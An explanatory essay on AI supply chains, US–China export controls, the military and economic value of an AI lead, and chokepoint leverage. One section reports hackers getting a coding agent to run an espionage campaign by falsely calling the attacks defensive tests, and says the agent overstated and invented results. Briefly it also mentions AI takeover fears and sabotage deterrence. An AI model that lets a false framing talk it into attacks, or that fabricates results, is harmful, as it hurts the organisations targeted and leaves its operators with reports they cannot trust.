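# AI supply chains, technological dominance and national security

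## Why governments treat AI leadership as a security matter

The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run artificial intelligence, from minerals and chipmaking tools to chips, data centers, electricity and the models themselves. No country has all of it within its borders. The US and Chinese governments both treat a lead in AI as a source of national power, and both try to control the parts of the chain they can reach. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and China has made producing its own a national goal.

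US export controls can apply even to chips that never enter China. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These firms rent compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, and Washington worries that rented compute is as useful to a rival as compute it owns. The rule may cause both the data center and the American company that designed the chips to lose a customer.

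The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule. It is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers and enforces export controls: legal requirements to obtain a government license before sending goods, software or technology to certain places or people. In this case, according to the announcement by BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed the work and wrote the rule. In the same announcement the bureau declared the United States committed to "the global adoption of American technology". Those two wishes, to spread the technology and to withhold it, pull against each other, and much of the dispute about AI and national security concerns the balance between them. (The announcement speaks of "super intelligence" chips. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term in place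 of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. AI developers usually mean by it a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The chips are ordinary AI chips.)

### The supply chain, step by step

The AI supply chain begins with materials. Chipmakers need very pure silicon, which they slice into thin discs called wafers, as well as specialized chemicals, gases such as helium, and metals such as gallium. They also need tools, and the most demanding is the lithography machine, which uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it.

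Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that most AI developers want. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, designs the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. Nvidia has no factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The most important foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council issue brief (Brackett, 2026), names TSMC as the leading example of a handful of firms with "outsize importance" to the whole industry.

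A fast processor is not much use if data reaches it slowly. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and mount the stacks right beside the processor. Joining the parts this way is called advanced packaging, and Brackett counts it among the bottlenecks that keep the United States from making finished AI chips at home.

The finished chips go by the thousands into data centers, which also need networking equipment, cooling and a lot of electricity. There a developer trains a model. The model predicts text or other data, a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and this repeats an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time, are called frontier labs. The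 leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Finally, the developer decides how people get access to the model. If it keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet, it can refuse a customer or cut one off later. If it publishes the weights, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can recall.

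A government can intervene at any of these points, but more easily at some than at others. Customs officers can stop a lithography machine the size of a bus, but not a file of model weights that is already on thousands of computers. A step is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they, or their governments, can cut others off.

The description above omits much of the chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divided the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and compared them with 117 policy and regulatory documents from around the world. About a third of the references in those documents concerned just four elements, including public subsidies and standards bodies, while a third of the 137 elements were never mentioned. Liu and Turobov found that policymakers notice the familiar end product but miss the materials, packaging and networking hardware it depends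 on.

Liu and Turobov also distinguish between where a supplier has its headquarters and where the work takes place, which political debate tends to conflate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. The difference determines what a government can do, since pressuring a company is not the same as closing a factory, though they caution that neither link by itself proves government control. Their counts measure how widely a country takes part, not how hard its positions are to replace, and a single irreplaceable position may be worth more than twenty easily replaced ones.

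### What AI has to do with security

National security, in the narrow sense, is a state's ability to protect its people, territory and institutions from attack and coercion. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) puts this bluntly: "No adversary or danger should be able to hold America at risk." A strategic advantage is something a state can do to a rival, or in spite of one, that the rival cannot do in return. A state may use such an advantage in war, but also in bargaining, where the possibility of its use is often enough.

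Officials give several independent reasons for treating AI leadership as a security matter, though the link is less obvious than they tend to assume. The most direct reason is military, since advanced technologies shorten the time for decisions and extend the reach of armed forces, as the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) argues. A second is that supply chains are vulnerable. The same strategy warns that adversaries look for ways to disrupt them, including through control over the mining, refining and export of critical minerals. A third is fear of how rivals might use the models themselves. According to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), American officials suspected that entities in China could turn advanced American models against US infrastructure, and China's leaders have the same fear in reverse.

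The White House also argues for AI leadership on the grounds that the technology's future is uncertain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, might bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", and nobody can say exactly what they would be or when they would arrive. On this view, the leading country is less likely to be surprised. The argument has some force, but it works only if being ahead lets a government see a breakthrough coming and prepare for it. Taken alone, it would also justify racing in any field whose future is unclear.

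American policy goes beyond these reasons and treats leadership as a goal in itself rather than a means to safety. Congress declared in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* that national security requires the country to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. The 2026 strategy treats leadership in science and technology as "itself a national security objective". Nobody then has to show what a particular lead is good for, which makes the policy easier to defend and harder to test.

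A government can seek a technological advantage through its own progress or through denial, which means keeping a technology from a rival. (This differs from "deterrence by denial", the military term for discouraging an attack by making sure that it would gain nothing.) The 2026 strategy adds a third option, mutual restraint, and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons as agreements that kept advantages from competitors while saving American resources for other things. Although the government talks of winning a race, the strategy also warns against contests in which a capable adversary can answer each American move with less effort.

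### Three aims behind the word "dominance"

Technological dominance means a position so strong that rivals can neither match it nor do without it. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An executive order of January 2025 had already made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". This language is recent, but both parties share the concern. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented a National Security Memorandum on AI in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024).

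The word covers at least three aims: having the best technology, having others depend on it, and not depending on others.

The plainest reason is that governments want the best technology, though their official texts are less uniform about this than the slogans suggest. The White House's 2026 strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only a "competitive advantage" in military AI. In China, the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) call for "a leading position in scientific and technological development". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this document as highly authoritative: it lists the Party's priorities, which the legislature then turns into a detailed five-year plan. The English version of that plan by EUCLERA, an EU-funded project, is titled *Outline of the 15th Five-Year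 Plan (2026-2030)* and has "a dominant position" in the corresponding passage, but the stronger word is a translator's choice and therefore weak evidence of a more ambitious goal.

Beijing's idea of leading also differs somewhat from Washington's. The Central Committee wants China to "gain the edge in AI industrial application", which is a goal about adoption (the spread of a technology through an economy or an army) rather than invention. The five-year plan is cautious on AGI. Trivium China noted in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* that the plan promises to "explore development paths", and that this was the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document.

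Getting others to depend on one's technology is a different goal from having the best technology, since the most widespread product is often not the best one. According to the introduction to the American action plan, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The 2025 US security strategy lists having US technology and standards "drive the world forward" among the country's "core, vital interests", MeriTalk reported. China's plan similarly envisages a bigger role in setting global standards for AI governance, a new international organization for AI cooperation, and application centers in developing countries, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*.

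Brackett thinks whose models the world builds on deserves as much attention as whose equipment runs the telephone networks. In 2025, developers on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, downloaded more models from Chinese providers than from American ones. The comparison with telephone networks probably overstates the control this gives model makers, because a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever its maker does, though it would still depend on the maker for the next version.

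China's documents are most emphatic about not depending on other countries. The Central Committee calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs across entire chains in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials, and the five-year plan lists high-performance AI chips as a task. This is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors, as DigiChina's *Forum* recognizes. The United States also seeks self-reliance, which the White House calls resilience. It means avoiding "overreliance on vulnerable technologies and supply chains", bringing production home where possible and buying from trusted partners where not. Governments with fewer resources call their own version sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a country controls itself at one or more steps of the chain.

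These aims can conflict. Suppose a Chinese lab wants to buy Nvidia's best chips. If Washington allows the sale, the lab remains dependent on an American supplier, but it also gets better technology and may catch up with its American competitors. If Washington refuses, the lab has to use weaker chips, and Chinese chip designers gain a customer with no alternative. Beijing faces a similar dilemma. Foreign chips would help its labs now, while forcing them to buy Chinese ones would help Huawei but might hold the labs back for years. Saying that a policy serves "dominance" therefore doesn't specify which of these results it is meant to achieve.

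### Two disputed questions

One dispute is about how export controls on chips turn into an advantage. The rival must first be unable to get the chip through a middleman or make a substitute. The shortage must then slow its AI development, and the slowdown must affect its military or economic strength for long enough to matter. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Congress anticipated one such failure in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which notes that controls by a single country are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere.

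The other dispute is whether a country that restricts its own AI industry destroys the advantage it is trying to protect. A company that cannot sell abroad earns less, and so has less to spend on its next product. The same concern appears in the 2018 act, which says, right after tying national security to technological leadership, that such leadership "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets". The act also obliges officials to keep evaluating how export controls affect that competitiveness.

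Opponents of regulation extend the argument to domestic rules. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a remark the R Street Institute quoted in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The argument seems to apply most strongly to a deliberate slowdown of AI development. The 2026 strategy explicitly rejects that course, stating that guarding against dangerous new technologies "cannot mean halting technological progress".

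Lost export revenue, the cost of complying with a safety rule and months of forgone research are different kinds of loss, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. The two governments also do not act as if every restriction were self-defeating. The Central Committee asks for stronger governance of AI, with better laws and ethical codes, in the same paragraph that promises to spread AI through the whole economy. MacCarthy proposes that both countries test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons before release, under standards that apply to Chinese and American developers alike. Such a rule would impose some burden, but if it bound both sides, neither would necessarily fall behind the other.

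## What a lead in AI is worth

How much a country would lose by falling behind in AI depends on what it gains by being ahead. Analysts sometimes measure a lead as a ratio of compute, but when they argue about its value, they mostly measure it in months of progress. A six-month lead could be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Better AI might make an army more effective, help spies and hackers, raise economic output, or speed up AI research. These routes to power work at very different speeds, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

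### Targeting in the Iran war

The US military has already relied heavily on AI to find targets in a war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven, made by the American software company Palantir, analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools were cutting work that once took hours or days to seconds. *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (RealClearWire, 2026) takes his remark as proof that the military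 advantage has arrived.

The gain in speed seems real, but its effect on the outcome of the war is much harder to find. By July, O'Connor writes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Finding targets faster doesn't help an army much if it runs out of them before its enemy gives up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

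Speed does not bring accuracy either. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026) explained in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record of it. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, so how far Maven was to blame remains unknown.

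A stale record could also have misled a slower staff, but they would have had more time to notice. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars. It found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology was introduced. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but it counts against the assumption that better technology makes strikes more precise.

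It is less clear how much of this depends on having the best model. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, it had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). A system like Maven also needs sensors, networks, up-to-date records and officers who know when to distrust it. In a RAND report on how AI could reshape warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) concluded that the US military might have to change important aspects of how it operates to exploit the technology. Such changes take years, and a newer model doesn't remove the need for them. The Iran war is also poor evidence of what a few months' lead over China would be worth, because Iran isn't a leading AI power.

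### Espionage and hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had falsely presented the attacks to the model as tests of defenses. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in only at a few decision points.

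Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore measures the labor saved, not the damage done, though saved labor matters a good deal to an intelligence service with more targets than staff. The group was using an American model, so whatever it gained came from access to a rival's technology rather than from a Chinese lead in AI.

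AI has since become much better at this work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that over eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt, though none finished. By July some models could finish. British and American government testers ran models on a 32-step simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the strongest American models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot, completed it in one out of ten. The testers had switched off safeguards on the American models, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

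A lead like the one in those results could matter for a few months. A country whose companies have the first model able to find a certain kind of software flaw can repair its own systems before anyone else has such a model, or exploit the flaw in other people's systems. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. But a head start is worth little to defenders if they can't install repairs quickly, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that models may already find flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

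Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, and they conclude that AI doesn't yet create access where basic security is sound. But they also describe a test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Good basic security will stop many attacks, but perhaps not those by the best models.

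### Adoption and economic power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that putting a technology to use matters more than being first with it. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking the profits before others catch up. Ding thinks the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and are used in many industries. They raise productivity only after firms have reorganized around them, often decades after the invention. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, and for that it needs a large supply of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

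Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise from the late eighteenth century, Ding puts more weight on iron machinery than on the cotton mills that usually get the credit. France was strong in elite scientific training, but iron machinery spread through many trades in Britain because it had so many skilled mechanics. Before the First World War, Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. American factories had spread the use of machine tools to make interchangeable parts, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States altogether. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because computers spread more widely through its economy, helped by universities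 that had expanded computer science.

On this theory, a few months' lead in frontier models would have almost no effect on which country is richer in 2050. Counts of Chinese patents and papers would also be a poor guide to China's future power if, as Ding has argued, the country is weaker at spreading new technologies than its research output implies. China's leaders seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since they are seeking an edge in industrial applications of AI.

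Three cases are a small sample, and other factors affected each one. Japan's share and property bubble burst at the start of the 1990s, and its working-age population began to shrink later in the decade. Both would have held back growth whatever Japanese firms did with computers. Invention and adoption are also hard to separate, because the engineers who improve a technology often also teach others to use it.

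AI might not follow the pattern for two further reasons. First, a country might be unable to adopt AI as widely as it would like. Latecomers could usually obtain earlier general-purpose technologies. Britain banned the export of much of its machinery until 1843, for example, but the machines spread abroad anyway. AI depends on chips that very few firms can make, and a developer that doesn't release its model weights can cut off foreign users. Second, AI may help firms adopt it by rewriting their software or training their staff, which could shorten adoption from decades to years. Sceptics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reply that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

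In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the US policy institute RAND, Jackson (2026) describes the competition as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson argues that a country that reaches advanced AI after a rival could still pull ahead later if it withstands those shocks better. Michael Mazarr, also a RAND researcher, makes a related point in a piece promoted by RAND, writing that the leading countries "will not merely have the best AI models" but will also have built up skills in government and the wider public.

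### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument that a lead of even a few months matters rests mainly on AI improving itself. Models already write code and run experiments for the companies that train them. If this work brings the next model sooner, and that model helps even more, progress accelerates.

A short lead in AI could become valuable if AI speeds up research. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and AI then doubles the pace of research in both, first in the leader and six months later in the follower. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. At ten times the old pace, it would make five years' worth. The gap in what the two countries' systems can do therefore grows even though the lead in time stays the same. The lead in time would also grow if the follower had too little compute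 to speed up its own research as much.

Evidence for the first step of this process became much stronger in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace by about 1.7. That figure put actual progress five months ahead of the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, which many had thought too fast.

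Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

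A second piece of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed 13 of the company's models for METR. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

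AI may not be the cause of a faster fall in loss, though. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once in a series of larger training runs. Working through that backlog would produce much the same curve, which would flatten again once the backlog was gone.

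Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broader indexes of capability show no break in the trend to match OpenAI's. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

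METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore the more relevant evidence, although METR acknowledges that the share it credits to AI is a guess. If the estimate is roughly right, the feedback exists but hasn't yet made a short lead enormous. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead is worth what a one-year lead was before. The value of a short lead now depends on whether the pace keeps rising. The reactions collected in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) ranged from the doubts of many sceptics to the view of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AIs might take over within six to twelve months.

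### Could a lead become decisive?

Some writers think this feedback could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to secure "preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. This is much more than ordinary superiority, since the United States had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still did not get the outcome it wanted.

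The argument is that a country could automate AI research and soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Its AI scientists would then design new weapons and defenses faster than anyone else could respond. If they found a way to locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile shield that nothing gets through, even a nuclear power could no longer resist. Dario Amodei has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes this line as evidence that AI companies take the idea seriously.

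Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attempt to disable an arsenal might miss dozens of warheads. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence had planned them. They themselves think nobody can really predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent. That is fair, but this uncertainty weakens confident claims of a decisive advantage as much as confident denials.

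Theft might also erode the lead before it became decisive. A model's weights are a file, and in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. A thief would still need the compute to run the model at scale, so theft would narrow the gap without necessarily closing it.

Even a government that could win might decide that its losses would be too great. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a country get its way with negligible losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might subdue a rival and still lose cities to missiles it failed to stop.

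### The sabotage argument

Rivals may fear a lead in AI even if they aren't sure it would be decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on that fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if one great power raced to build superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centers. Because every country knows this, they argue, none can safely race for dominance.

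"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to stop a rival's dangerous AI project before it succeeds. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, though nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. If the paper is right, a runaway lead is worth less than it appears, because others become more likely to destroy it as it nears success.

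Wildeford and Delaney reply that AI lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress toward superintelligence comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A rival may not see what is happening inside a data center, a sabotaged project might recover elsewhere, and the attacker would risk a war. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis also finds that the proposal in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

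Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems doing AI research with no people involved is a usable red line. They add that vague threats can deter too, since nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has tested it. Abecassis worried that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be moved underground easily. These arguments respond well to the claim that sabotage is impossible, but not to the fear that it would start a war.

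Better protection for a lead in AI could make an attack on it more violent. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the theory requires an AI project to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the model, yet open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage the project. If developers secured their projects against hackers and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), regard as dangerously unstable.

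Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 percent likely that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and, given both, 60 percent likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). The inputs are personal judgments, but they show how a series of steps that each seem likely can be unlikely as a whole. The attacks require only the first two steps, so their chance is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), which is very high for one nuclear power attacking another.

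Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Others would rather reduce the reasons for an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems harder to disrupt and to develop counters to any AI-enabled weapons a rival might field. Their strategy is meant to protect the United States if it comes second, rather than to win the race or slow it, and the better it works, the less a rival's lead is worth.

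### When a few months matter

If Ding is right, a lead of a few months hardly matters for economic growth. A country that gets a model six months late but uses it well for twenty years will do better than one that gets it early and uses it badly. A short lead also matters little to an army in peacetime, since it may need years to absorb the technology it already has. The lead could matter more if war broke out while only one side had a useful capability, but no country can plan for the two to coincide.

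A lead of months matters more in hacking, where the first country to have a new capability can repair its own systems or break into others' before its rivals have it too. The benefit ends when they catch up, so to keep benefiting, the country must be first to each new capability and use it before they do.

A lead of a few months could matter enormously only if AI research becomes largely automated and keeps accelerating. Even then, the leader would have to keep its model weights secure, have enough compute to exploit them, avoid sabotage, keep control of its own systems, and turn research into weapons or economic output before others caught up. The evidence that AI speeds up research is good enough that governments can't dismiss this possibility, but it doesn't show when such a lead would be decisive. A policy that sets a rival back by six months in 2026 might therefore be very valuable,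 or its effect might run out before the period when a lead would matter.

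## How a place in the supply chain becomes leverage

To set a rival back, a government must control something that the rival can't easily get elsewhere. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it against others. Many scholars had instead expected globalization to make such control rare. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted that the United States looked like the hub of the world's economic networks, but they expected other hubs to appear and the imbalance to shrink.

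### How networks form hubs

A bank that joins a payment network wants to reach as many other banks as possible, so it picks the network that most of them already use. Its arrival makes that network slightly more attractive to the next bank. Firms at the center also see more business than anyone else and learn from it, which gives others another reason to connect to them. Eventually most of the traffic runs through a few hubs. Leaving is then hard, because a bank that leaves alone loses its connection to all the banks that stay.

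This leverage can arise unplanned, when firms build hubs to save money and governments later discover that they can use them. One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a competing system owned by the New York bank now called Citibank. But SWIFT created a much bigger dependence than the one they avoided. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

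A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard can observe every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Governments have used SWIFT in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions.

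Both effects, monitoring users and cutting off their access, exist in the AI supply chain, but their strength varies by step. Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers used its model through an online service. A company that sells chips learns much less about what the buyer does with them, so a government can use chips to cut off access more effectively than to monitor use.

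To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a government also needs institutions that can control it. American companies handled so much of the world's internet traffic that Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called surveillance "a home game for us". But according to Farrell and Newman, the US government had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off, so it could monitor traffic but not block it. Similarly, SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the EU's powers over finance were so fragmented that it could control SWIFT only when all the member states agreed on sanctions.

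### What leverage requires

A supplier has leverage only if there are few others like it. Farrell and Newman give oil as a counterexample, because so many countries sell it that no single seller controls the market. Replacing the supplier must also be slow. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft take about 70 to 80 percent of the revenue from cloud infrastructure (rented computing and storage). Other providers exist, but fewer than 1 percent of customers switch in a given year, because moving is difficult and expensive. A government that wants to use this leverage must have legal power over the supplier and be able to bear its own losses when sales stop.

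The British figures come from *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute. The paper proposes three tests for deciding which dependencies deserve a government's attention. Exposure is how much a country depends on a technology and how hard that technology would be to replace. Strategic importance is what the country would lose without it. Feasibility is whether the government can realistically do anything about the dependence, for instance by building its own capacity, finding other suppliers or using its buying power.

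The tests are most useful for ruling out government interventions. A country may import its entire supply of a component but suffer little if it loses access, in which case Sim and colleagues recommend leaving the matter to the market. British dependence on American cloud companies passes the first two tests but mostly fails the third. UKCloud, a British-owned provider, collapsed, and Sim and colleagues expect further attempts to build a national rival to be costly, slow and very unlikely to work. They would rather the government protect its most sensitive uses of the cloud and push for common standards.

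A supplier's government can apply the same tests to its customers. It has most leverage over a country that is highly exposed to an important technology and can't feasibly replace it. By this standard the Netherlands should have a lot of leverage, since ASML is the only source of EUV lithography machines, but Sim and colleagues think the Dutch could make only limited use of it. ASML sells its most advanced machines to very few customers and works closely with them to improve the machines, so cutting off a main market could, in the extreme case, ruin the company. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its security. The warning about ruin applies only to the largest markets, though, since ASML has prospered without ever delivering an EUV machine to China.

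### How much pressure a cut-off can exert

An example with invented numbers shows why leverage tends to wear out. Suppose a country buys a component from a single foreign supplier. Losing the supply would cost the country V = $2 billion a month, and building a replacement would take T = 24 months. A cut-off could then cost it at most V × T = $48 billion. That is also the largest concession the threat could force, because the country would rather endure the cut-off than concede something that costs it more.

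The real pressure would be lower. A six-month stockpile would reduce the loss to $36 billion, smugglers would bring in some of the component, and firms would save what they have for the most valuable uses. The formula assumes that the damage stops when the replacement arrives, which is reasonable for most components but questionable for AI chips. If AI research is accelerating, a country that was short of compute for two years might remain behind long after the shortage ended.

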